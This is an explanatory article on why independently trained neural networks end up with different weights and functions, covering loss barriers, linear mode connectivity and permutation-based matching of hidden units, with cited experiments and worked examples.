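In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) made an early comparison of the weights and predictions of independently trained networks. They trained image classifiers of three designs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Versions of a network saved at different points in the same training run had largely similar weights and predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights had "essentially orthogonal" weight vectors, meaning that their cosine similarity was close to zero, and they labelled many more images differently.

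The near-zero cosine is weak evidence on its own that the networks learned different functions. Two random lists of 274,000 numbers, about as many as a small image network has weights, typically have a cosine within about 0.002 of zero, so two such networks are already nearly orthogonal before training begins. The disagreement about labels is better evidence, because reordering the hidden units could produce a near-zero cosine but would not change the labels. It shows that Fort and colleagues' networks had learned different functions, although they reached similar accuracy.

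Laurent and colleagues looked for exceptions among 1,000 independently trained networks of a larger design, ResNet-18, on a 100-class version of the task. They compared the networks' predictions in pairs and found that the amount of disagreement hardly varied. They concluded that the chance of training two similar networks is extremely low. Symmetries alone therefore cannot explain why networks trained independently on such tasks have different weights.

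Differences also appear inside the networks. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. They changed only the random starting weights, keeping even the order of the images the same. Each network classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly.

To compare the networks without pairing their units, Mehrer and colleagues measured how differently each layer responded to the two images in every pair drawn from 1,000 test images, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. They then calculated the squared correlation between two networks' lists of distances, which would be 100% if the distances in both lists rose and fell in exact proportion. The first layers of the ten networks agreed closely, but agreement fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. Agreement fell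 about as much between networks trained on separate sets of images from the same categories.

Mehrer and colleagues still found 88% agreement in the last layer when they averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between those averages. Most of the difference lay in how the networks arranged individual images within a category. Training does not reward placing one photograph of a dog closer to a second than to a third, so that arrangement can vary between networks. Agreement was high after the first pass through the training data and declined as the networks became more accurate, which suggests that training itself makes the networks diverge.

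The size of the effect depends on the measure and the task. Agreement in the last layer was 74% with Euclidean distances between activations and 44% with correlation-based distances. *Visual perception of liquids* describes 100 networks with different starting weights and training orders that matched human judgements about equally well. Their activations were very similar according to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares the patterns of activation in two networks. In the first layer, the score was just below its maximum of 1. So different starting weights do not have to produce very different internal responses. The final weights differ even when the responses are similar, because the hidden units can still be in any order.

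### How far a weight has to move

Final weights also differ because they still contain part of their random starting values. A unit with 512 incoming connections typically starts with weights of about 0.0625 in size. If each connection carries an activation of 1, training has to add only 1/512, or about 0.002, to each weight to raise the unit's total input by 1. That is 3% of the typical starting size. With n connections the proportion is 1/√(2n), so it gets smaller as the layer gets wider.

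After such a change, each weight would still be very close to its random starting value. The learned part would be hard to see in any single weight, even though the 512 small changes together have a large effect. Two networks that learned the same small changes from different starting weights would therefore have almost uncorrelated weights, and reordering their units would not make the weights match.

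This calculation gives the smallest movement of the weights that could produce one particular change. Real training has to fit thousands of examples at once and usually moves the weights further. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and gradually removes the starting values. How much of the starting values remains after training depends on the width of the network, the length of training and settings such as weight decay.

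### Why the order of the examples matters

A model with a single weight w is enough to show how data order alone can change the result. Let the loss for an example with target y be (w − y)²/2, so that the rate of change is w − y, and use a step size of 0.5. Each step then moves w halfway to the target. Starting from w = 0:

| Order of targets | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
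| 1, then 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The start and the examples are the same, but the final weights differ, because the most recent example has the most influence.

Such a difference can fade if the step size shrinks during training. If the step size is 1 for the first example and 1/2 for the second, both orders end at 0.5, the weight with the lowest average loss. Continuing with step sizes of 1/3, 1/4 and so on keeps w equal to the average of all the targets so far, which does not depend on their order. The starting weight also loses its influence. When two copies with different weights process the same examples with a step size of 0.5, each step halves the gap between them, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps.

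Both kinds of difference fade because the loss is convex. Its graph is a single bowl, so runs that start in different places move toward the same bottom. Some convex losses have a flat bottom with many equally good points, but none has two valleys separated by a ridge.

A loss with two valleys, by contrast, can drive runs with nearly equal starting weights apart. The loss (w² − 1)² is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and has a ridge at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.01 moves to about 0.014, and a run that starts at −0.01 moves to about −0.014. The gap grows by about 40% per step at first and ends at 2, when the runs settle at 1 and −1, and further training will not close it. If different training orders put a weight on opposite sides of such a ridge in the first few examples, the rest of training widens the difference. Networks with hidden units have non-convex losses, with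 at least one valley for every ordering of those units.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single starting weight in image classifiers by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else in training the same. Linear models, which have a convex loss and no hidden units, still followed nearly the same path through weight space and gave the same label for every test image. When one hidden layer was added, the runs diverged and ended with different accuracies.

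In a deeper network, ResNet-14, the effect appeared within a few passes through the data. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one pass, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished training with about 90% accuracy but different weights.

### Separating starting weights from data order

Most comparisons of independently trained networks change the starting weights and the data order together. Summers and Dinneen changed them separately, training 100 networks for each source of randomness while holding the other sources fixed. Their results for ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 show how much each source matters:

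| What varied between runs | Spread in accuracy (standard deviation, percentage points) | Test images that two networks labelled differently |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding by the hardware | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

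Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. Graphics processors carry out many additions at once, not always in the same order, so two runs with the same seed can end with different weights. Summers and Dinneen could switch this variation off in the software they used, cuDNN, but training then took roughly 15% longer.

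The effects of changing the starting weights and changing the data order are not additive. New starting weights make two networks' predictions disagree about as much as a new data order does, and changing everything at once produces no more disagreement than either change alone. The difference between two networks therefore can't be divided into, for instance, 60% from the starting weights and 40% from the data order. Any change that alters the weights at all leads to roughly the full amount of disagreement, and keeping the starting weights fixed would not have made these networks' predictions noticeably more alike.

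The pattern also held for a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, where a minimal change to one weight led to 20.6% disagreement and varying every source led to 20.7%. It was weaker on MNIST, an easy task of recognising handwritten digits, where the figures were 0.30% and 0.56% respectively.

Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with a small language model that predicts the next word in newspaper text, again with 100 runs for each source. Pairs of models disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the starting weights varied, 17.3% when only the random operations during training varied (such as temporarily switching off some of the units), and 17.7% after a minimal change to one weight. They did not test data order separately. The model had only 512 hidden units per layer, which is tiny by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about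 how much these choices matter in large language models.

### Measuring divergence with the loss barrier

Disagreement about labels shows that two networks compute different functions. It does not show whether their weights lie in the same valley of the loss or in different ones. To find out, researchers calculate the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along that line, above the interpolated loss of the two ends:

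$$B(u,v)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\big[L(\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v)-\alpha L(u)-(1-\alpha)L(v)\big].$$

Here u and v are the two weight lists, and α sets the position on the line between them, with the plain average at α = 0.5. In the example with two valleys, the loss is 0 at the ends, 1 and −1, and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and every mixture of their weights along the line works about as well as the networks themselves.

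A barrier between two networks does not prove that they compute different functions. The small network and its swapped version both output 3 for a = 3 and b = 1. Averaging their weights gives a network with two hidden units, each with the fan-in (1, 0.5) and the outgoing weight −1, so it outputs −3.5 − 3.5 = −7. If the correct output is 3, the squared error is 0 for both original networks and 100 for the averaged one.

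In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used barriers to find when in training the data order stops determining which valley a network ends up in. They trained a network for t steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They measured how far the percentage of misclassified images rose along the line between the copies' final weights, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

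When the copies separated at the very start, only the smallest network, a digit classifier, had no barrier. For the others, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. Copies that separated later had lower barriers, and the barriers disappeared surprisingly early in training:

| Network | Task | Training completed before the copies could separate without a barrier |
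|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 reached this point later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it at any of the starting points that Frankle and colleagues tried. They also tested whether copies made later had lower barriers only because they had less time to drift apart. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, they gave every pair of copies a full-length training run after the split, and the results were practically the same.

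Copies without a barrier between them can still have very different weights. When copies of ResNet-20 separated 3% of the way through training, the distance between their final weights was more than half the distance the network travels during all of training. For copies of ResNet-50 that separated 20% of the way through, it was about a quarter. The distance between copies declined smoothly as they separated later, with no visible change where the barrier vanished.

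Frankle and colleagues also found that the number of test images two copies labelled differently hardly depended on when the copies had separated. This reconciles these early dates with a result from Summers and Dinneen, who kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, introduced randomness only then, and found that the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. The early part of training can determine which valley a network reaches without determining where in the valley it stops or how it labels borderline images.

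### Changing a single weight

Frankle and colleagues' copies received different data at every step after the split, so their experiment could not show how small a difference would have been enough. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness. Their method, spawn-and-perturb, trains a network for t steps, makes two copies and slightly changes the weights of one. Both copies then process the same examples in the same order, with the same random alterations and identical hardware rounding. Without the change, the copies would finish with exactly the same weights, so any difference at the end must come from the change.

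The researchers varied the size, timing and direction of the change. They expressed its size as a fraction of the overall size of the starting weights. They took its direction from either random noise or one extra training step on a random batch of examples.

In a ResNet-20 with random starting weights, a change of 0.01% in the direction of an extra training step produced a large barrier by the end of training. Changing only one weight out of about a million, by about 0.01% of a typical starting weight, still produced a barrier. That change is much smaller than the variation that rounding causes on ordinary hardware.

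Sensitivity fell quickly, and the same changes produced much lower barriers when the researchers applied them just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. At the start, random noise and changes along the direction of a training step led to similarly high barriers. Later, networks tolerated random noise better.

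Raising the step size more gradually at the beginning made networks less sensitive, as did using a wider network with fewer layers, but even the two together did not eliminate barriers after a change at the start. The evidence on other settings is less clear. The paper's main text reports that larger batches of examples make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, while its appendix reports the opposite for both.

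The butterfly in the title refers to chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small disturbances can grow exponentially. A small disturbance can also make copies of a network differ after training, but when Kwok and colleagues tested for exponential growth, they found it in neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier.

### Whether the hidden units changed places

A barrier between two copies could arise simply because some hidden units had exchanged roles, as in the small network and its swapped version. Kwok and colleagues checked this with unit matching, a search for the reordering of one network's hidden units that best fits the other's. The right reordering would have removed the barrier if the copies had differed only in the order of their units, but the barriers did not fall.

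Matching algorithms do not always find the best order of the units, so a better one might still lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same kind of algorithm lowers barriers between networks with different starting weights, which should be the harder case. The copies' activations also support their view. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar activations in their last layers according to CKA, a score that reordering the units does not affect. The small initial change had apparently led the copies to learn somewhat different functions.

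Some units may still have moved. For the ResNets, the matching algorithm tended to move more units in pairs of networks that had diverged further, although the link was weak. For the transformers that Kwok and colleagues tested, the algorithm moved none. This is plausible for copies that begin with almost the same weights, since each unit has an obvious counterpart at the start. Independently trained networks have no such counterparts, so this result does not show that reordering is unimportant for them.

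### Weight distance is a poor guide to the barrier

In Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments on CIFAR-10, the barrier between two networks grew roughly exponentially with the distance between their weights, and the relationship was strong across several training settings. If a larger distance reliably meant a higher barrier, one could use the distance to judge whether two networks had ended up in the same valley.

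This pattern did not hold in other experiments. Kwok and colleagues took a larger network, ResNet-50, that they had already trained on one image task, made two copies, changed one slightly and trained both on a second task. When the first task had 100 classes and the second had 10, the copies ended about 39 apart after a 0.001% change and about 40 apart after a 1% change. Both barriers were zero to two decimal places. When the first task had 10 classes and the second had 100, copies ended as much as 71 apart with a barrier of only 0.01.

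The link was weaker still for language models. The researchers used models from MultiBERTs, a public collection of BERT language models trained from different seeds. They trained slightly different copies of the same model on a new task and found that how far apart the copies were had little or no correlation with the barrier between them. The experiments did not compare models from different seeds with one another.

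Frankle and colleagues had already concluded that there is "no clear interpretation" of the distance between two networks' weights. For *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of networks under different settings. They typically found the similarity of the networks' outputs more informative than the distance between their weights. Distance may still predict the barrier within a single design and training procedure, as it did for ResNet-20, but researchers would have to measure that relationship separately for each design.

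## What remains different after hidden units are matched

Since the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, a fairer comparison would first reorder one network's units to line up with the other's. In 2022 Rahim Entezari and others conjectured that, for two networks trained separately by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of examples), some order of the second network's hidden units very probably brings the loss barrier between the two close to zero. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) restate the conjecture this way in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*.

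If the conjecture is true, separate training runs reach valleys that are copies of one valley with the hidden units reordered. Even after reordering, the networks may have different weights and compute different functions. The conjecture could therefore still hold for Fort and colleagues' networks, which labelled many images differently.

### Matching units by their weights

Weight matching is a search for the order that minimises the Euclidean distance between two networks' weights. Suppose that a second training run of the small network from the first section ended with these weights:

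| Unit | Fan-in | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| First network, unit 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| First network, unit 2 | (0, 1) | −3 |
| Second network, unit 1 | (0.2, 1.1) | −2.8 |
| Second network, unit 2 | (1.9, −0.1) | 1.2 |

The score for a pair of units is the sum of the products of their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights. The two units numbered 1 score 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.1 + 1 × (−2.8) = −2.4, and the two numbered 2 score −3.7, for a total of −6.1. Pairing each network's unit 1 with the other's unit 2 gives scores of 5.0 and 9.5, for a total of 14.5. Reordering does not change the Euclidean length of a weight list, so the order with the highest total score also gives the smallest distance. Swapping the second network's units reduces the distance from 6.43 to 0.39.

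The assignment problem is to choose partners from a table of scores so that the total is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of units. For 512 units, this is on the order of a hundred million steps, which a computer can do quickly, even though the units can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways.

In a network with several hidden layers, the score for a pair of units also depends on the order of the units in the neighbouring layers. The full problem is to choose a permutation P for every hidden layer ℓ that minimises

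$$\sum_{\ell}\big\|W_\ell^{A}-P_\ell\,W_\ell^{B}\,P_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big\|^2,$$

where A and B are the two networks and the input and output layers keep their order. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Theus and colleagues describe a common approximation. It starts from some order for every layer, picks one layer and holds its neighbours fixed. That leaves an ordinary assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves. The procedure then moves to another layer and continues until no layer's order changes. No step can increase the distance, but the search may stop at an order that is not the best one.

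Weight matching needs no data, but it assumes that units with the same role have similar weights. It also corrects only the order of the units. If someone rescaled the second network's unit 2 by 10, to a fan-in of (19, −1) and an outgoing weight of 0.12, weight matching would still pair the units correctly, but the distance after matching would be about 17 instead of 0.39.

### Matching units by their activations

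Activation matching pairs units that respond alike. The method runs both networks on the same inputs, records every hidden unit's activations, and correlates each unit in one network with each unit in the same layer of the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the highest total correlation.

For the inputs (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (1, 2), the first network's unit 1 has activations 6, 0 and 2. The second network's unit 2 has activations 5.6, 0 and 1.7, which correlate at 0.999 with those of the first network's unit 1. The second network's unit 1 has activations 1.7, 0.5 and 2.4, which correlate with them at 0.47. Activation matching therefore also swaps the units.

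Rescaling a unit does not change these correlations. One can also solve each layer's pairing separately and exactly, because a unit's activations do not depend on the order of units in other layers. But the result depends on the chosen inputs. Two units that respond alike on those inputs may differ on others, and a unit that is never active has no correlation with any other. The method also does not use outgoing weights, so it can pair units that affect the next layer differently.

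Both methods give every unit exactly one partner, whether or not it has a real counterpart.

### Early support for the conjecture

The best-known test of the conjecture is *Git Re-Basin* (2023), by Samuel Ainsworth and others. They used weight matching and other methods to reorder the units of independently trained image classifiers, and found cases in which the barrier nearly disappeared. Theus and colleagues note that two of the methods closely resemble earlier ones by Singh and Jaggi (2020), and that the ResNets that reached a zero barrier had been modified to use LayerNorm. Later work extended the result to ResNets with batch normalisation by recalculating the averages and standard deviations used in the normalisation.

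The networks also had to be unusually wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, Ainsworth's group had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of four before reordering lowered the barrier enough. Widening a network by a factor of 32 gives it about a thousand times as many weights between hidden layers. Many researchers thought width helped because a wider layer's units can be ordered in more ways, making a good order more likely to exist. Experiments without reordering have since cast doubt on that explanation.

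### Matched weights are still far apart

If weight matching removed the barrier by making the weights nearly equal, the distance between the two networks should fall close to zero. In their 2024 experiments, Ito and colleagues measured it before and after matching:

| Network | Task | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.04 |
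| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.18 |
| Fully connected | MNIST (digits) | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.03 |

A negative barrier means that the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals. Although the barriers are small, most of the distance between the matched networks' weights remains. If two weight vectors of equal length start at right angles, reducing the distance between them by 6.6% raises their cosine similarity from 0 to only about 0.13, and reducing it by 20.3% raises it to about 0.36. The matched networks would still appear to have little in common if their weights were compared directly.

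A second check confirms that the matched networks are not close to each other. If they were, the slope and curvature of the loss around each one would be enough to predict the barrier between them. For VGG-11, the predicted barrier was 2.96 and the actual barrier was 0.04. For ResNet-20, the prediction was 7.52 and the actual barrier was 0.17.

Ito and colleagues explain why averaging works anyway by splitting each weight matrix into simple parts:

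$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part responds to one pattern of activations in the layer before, vᵢ, and sends one pattern to the next layer, uᵢ. The singular value sᵢ is the part's strength. Reordering the hidden units reorders the entries of the patterns but does not change the strengths. In ten networks trained from different seeds, the strengths in the hidden layers were almost the same, so the networks differed mainly in their patterns. Weight matching lined up the strongest patterns, which have the most influence on a layer's output.

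Aligning a few strong patterns in two weight matrices can preserve what the layer does when the matrices are averaged, while only slightly reducing the distance between them. Suppose a weight matrix has one part of strength 10 and 400 parts of strength 1. Its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths, 100 + 400 = 500. If another network's matrix has the same strengths but unrelated patterns, the squared distance between the two is 500 + 500 = 1,000. Aligning only the strong part reduces this to 400 + 400 = 800, so the distance falls from 31.6 to 28.3, or by 11%. The averaged matrix still responds to the strong pattern at full strength.

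Most of the remaining distance in this example comes from many weak parts that have little effect on typical inputs. Distance counts every weight equally, so it can greatly overstate how differently two matched layers behave.

### Averaging networks without matching them

In the 2025 paper, Ito and colleagues left out the matching altogether. They trained pairs of very wide networks from different seeds, averaged the weights position by position, and measured how far accuracy fell below that of the original networks:

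| Network | Task | Width compared with normal | Accuracy lost without matching (percentage points) | Accuracy lost with weight matching (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

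On average, matching made the result worse in three of the four cases and better on MNIST, but the standard deviations are too large to establish that matching does harm. The losses without matching are small, even though random starting weights give no reason to expect units at the same position to have the same role. Averaged networks also stayed accurate when Ito and colleagues first put one network's units in a random order, so the result cannot depend on a hidden correspondence between positions.

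A small example shows that averaging two networks can work even when their weights don't correspond position by position. If the small network has two spare hidden units whose weights are all zero, its four fan-ins are (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and its outgoing weights are 1, −3, 0 and 0. A copy with the spare units first has a zero wherever the original has a non-zero weight, so the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0. Their average has two copies of each working unit, with every weight halved. For a = 3 and b = 1, each pair of working units contributes 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the output, so the total is 1.5, half the original output of 3.

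The averaged network contains both originals side by side, at reduced strength. If the second network computed a different function, its output would be replaced in the average by a quarter of the sum of the two originals' outputs. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest, so the averaged network would choose the same labels as an ensemble, which averages the two originals' scores.

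Ito and colleagues found approximately this behaviour in wide networks. They call it layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. For a mixture with a share λ of network A and 1 − λ of network B, the output of layer ℓ is

$$f_\ell=\lambda^{\ell} f_\ell^{A}+(1-\lambda)^{\ell} f_\ell^{B}.$$

In an equal mixture, each layer halves the signal again. After four layers, the scores are an eighth of the average of the original networks' scores. If both originals gave scores of 4 and 0 to two classes, the mixture would give 0.5 and 0, and the probability of the first class would fall from 0.98 to 0.62. The predicted label would be the same, but the loss would be higher. The barriers in the wide networks came close to zero only after the researchers multiplied the scores by a constant, a correction called temperature calibration. They chose the constant using 20% of the test images and calculated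 the loss on the rest.

Real networks do not leave half their units idle, but the equation also holds if two weaker conditions are both met. One is that applying ReLU to a mixture of the two networks' inputs to a layer gives the same mixture of their separate outputs. The other, reciprocal orthogonality, is that each network's weights produce weighted sums of zero when applied to the other network's activations. Reciprocal orthogonality is easier to achieve in a wide layer if each network's weights respond to only a few patterns, because the other network's activations can then fall almost entirely outside those patterns. Weight decay encourages such weights, and when Ito and colleagues weakened it enough, both the ensemble behaviour and the low barrier disappeared.

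Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, then chose reorderings specifically to keep the two networks from interfering. For each hidden layer, their method looks for the permutation P that minimises the average over the data of

$$\big\|W_{\ell+1}^{A}\,P\,a_\ell^{B}\big\|^2+\big\|W_{\ell+1}^{B}\,P^{\top}a_\ell^{A}\big\|^2,$$

where a is a list of activations. The two terms measure how strongly each network's next layer would react to the other's activations. A variant uses the weights of neighbouring layers in place of the activations and needs no data.

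For VGG-11 at its normal width on CIFAR-10, the original networks had a mean accuracy of 86.7%. Averaging their weights without reordering the hidden units gave 60.9%, while averaging after weight matching gave 80.4% and the data-free variant gave 87.1%. Weight matching did better than the data-free variant only on MNIST, where it preserved the original accuracy of 97.6% and the variant gave 96.7%.

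The reorderings also worked for networks trained on different data. One ResNet-20 learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the other learned the remaining five, and each had the same five outputs. Ito and colleagues reordered one network and added the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids weakening the signal. The combined network labelled 83.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two originals. Weight matching did worse than no reordering in every test of this kind.

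A low barrier therefore does not prove that two networks' weights correspond. The barrier can be low because matching has aligned the networks' strongest patterns, or because the calculations of one barely affect those of the other. The improvement from 60.9% to 80.4% for the ordinary VGG-11 is better evidence of correspondence, since simple averaging failed and a search for similar weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. The averaged network was still more than six percentage points less accurate than the originals.

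### Matching transformers

Reordering alone leaves larger barriers between transformers. To match transformers, Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream. Their version of weight matching finds one rotation for the whole stream, reorders the units in each feed-forward layer, and pairs attention heads by comparing their query-key and value-output products.

They then added a procedure called learned matching, which starts from the result of weight matching and mixes the two networks in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40. Gradient descent adjusts the reorderings and the rotation to lower the mixture's loss on training data. These adjustments do not change the function either original network computes.

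The researchers tested the methods on small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens, and on two small language models of the GPT-2 design. All the models had six layers. These are the loss barriers:

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
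| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, rotating the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotation eliminated the barrier for the vision models but left a substantial barrier of 0.41 for the language models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the mixture gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average, than the unmixed models do.

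Learned matching minimises the loss of the mixture directly, so a zero barrier shows that a suitable transformation exists, but not that the paired units have the same role. However, learned matching left the order of the heads and feed-forward units almost exactly as weight matching had set it, and mainly changed the rotation. The two methods therefore paired nearly the same units, although one looks for similar weights and the other for a low loss. This is some evidence that the paired units do correspond. The language result comes from a single pair of models, both tiny by current standards.

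Tran and colleagues tested larger models and data sets. They reset selected parts of a transformer to new random weights, trained only those parts, and repeated this with different seeds. When they reset only the first attention layer, matching usually made linear mode connectivity possible. In six-layer models, it reduced the loss barrier to 7–12% of its unmatched size. Most of this reduction came from aligning the coordinates inside each head, since correcting the order of the heads alone left 62–91% of the barrier.

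When Tran and colleagues replaced the whole transformer, the matched networks had linear mode connectivity on small data sets but not on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after they tried many head orders and seeds. They suggest that the loss of larger models on larger data sets may be too complex for such connections.

A good match may exist even when an algorithm fails to find one. The list of known symmetries is incomplete, and Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to prove that a matching algorithm has found the best result. Their method, as they describe it, aligns heads and feed-forward units but does not rotate the residual stream. That rotation made the decisive difference for Theus and colleagues. The conjecture therefore remains open for large transformers.

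### Whether matching units exist

Barriers test the correspondence between units only indirectly. A more direct test is to look for each unit's counterpart in another network and measure how similar the two are. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this with four ImageNet classifiers trained from different starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

Li and colleagues correlated the activations of units in the same layer of two networks over the ImageNet validation images. In the convolutional layers, they treated each channel as a unit. A channel is a set of copies of one unit that share weights and respond to different parts of the image. They paired the channels in two ways. One-to-one matching gave every channel a different partner. Semi-matching paired each channel in the first network with the most similar channel in the second, so several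 could share a partner.

Many channels had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, and both methods usually gave them the same partner. Other channels had no good counterpart. Even with semi-matching, the worst-matched channels had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their partners. Matches were strongest in the first convolutional layer and weakest in the fourth. Measuring similarity by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, produced much the same pairs.

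One-to-one matching gave some channels a far worse partner than semi-matching did. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of channels for the same purpose. If one network represents faces with six channels and another with five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Reordering the channels cannot fix this, although both networks may hold the same information about faces.

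Groups of units can also correspond when the individual units do not. Suppose that two units in one network receive a and b as their inputs, and two units in another receive a + b and a − b. If a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, each input in the first network correlates with both inputs in the second at about 0.71 or −0.71. No unit has a clear partner, but either pair of inputs can be calculated from the other. Li and colleagues found signs of this in real networks. When they allowed a few units to predict one unit, or matched clusters of units, they found small groups that covered the same range of patterns in different networks, although the individual units differed.

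Their networks followed a design from 2012, and language models may behave differently. Wes Gurnee and others (2024) compared GPT-2 language models trained from different seeds and found that only a small share of units recurred across them. A matching algorithm pairs every unit, so if most units have no individual counterpart, most of the pairs will mean little.

### Designing units with fixed roles

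A designer could try to make matching unnecessary by treating the hidden units differently from the start. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study when this gives each unit the same role in every run, a property they call neuron identifiability. They consider layers whose weights have the form

$$W_{\text{eff}}=F+D\odot W.$$

Training adjusts only W, which starts from new random values in each run. F and D are tables of fixed numbers that all runs share, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Where D has a zero, F determines the corresponding weight, and training cannot change it.

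Suppose that D contains only ones and that F gives the first hidden unit a fixed fan-in of (10, 0) and the second (0, 10). The task requires one unit with the fan-in (12, 0) and one with (0, 11). If the first unit ends up with (12, 0), training has to add only (2, 0) to its weights and (0, 1) to the second unit's, and the squares of these additions sum to 5. If the units swap roles, training has to add (−10, 11) and (12, −10), and the squares sum to 465. Weight decay favours small trained weights, and gradient descent tends to do so even without it, so separate runs are likely to end in the first arrangement.

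This depends on the data. If a and b are equal in every example, only the sum of a unit's two incoming weights matters. Each unit's fixed incoming weights sum to 10, and the task requires sums of 12 and 11. The additions with the smallest sum of squares are now (1, 1) for one unit and (0.5, 0.5) for the other, and their squares sum to 2.5 whichever unit gets which addition. The units are therefore interchangeable on this data, even though the architecture has no exact symmetry between them. Bürgin and colleagues call such a symmetry data-dependent.

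Real data often comes close to this situation because its inputs are strongly related. A unit with no connection to a pixel can usually estimate that pixel's brightness from the neighbouring pixels. Removing different connections from different units therefore breaks the exact symmetry, but it may not stop the units from exchanging roles.

Bürgin and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a design by Lim and others (2024) that fixes some of each unit's weights. When the fixed weights were all zero, barriers between independently trained networks remained high, and matching lowered them about as much as it does for ordinary networks. When the fixed weights were large and random, fully connected networks had low barriers without matching, and the barriers between ResNets fell somewhat. Activation matching then barely improved on the original order of the units, which indicates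 that units at the same position had similar roles.

The number of independent ways in which the data varies also matters. In a layer with m units and data that varies in k directions, the theory guarantees a minimum gap between the units' fixed parts that is proportional to

$$\sqrt{k}\;m^{-2/k}.$$

With 64 units, this gap is about 200 times as large for k = 32 as for k = 2. In two dimensions, 64 fixed fan-ins are so close together that some units can exchange roles with little effect. Bürgin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two pairs of networks for each k. At the midpoint between two unmatched networks, accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32.

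Removing connections can be enough if each piece of information enters through only one input. In another test, the researchers used two random numbers as data and copied each into one to ten of a network's 20 inputs. They removed most of the connections at random by setting their weights to zero. Unmatched networks had low barriers when each number appeared in only one input and high barriers when it appeared in many, because most units could then still receive both numbers through their remaining connections.

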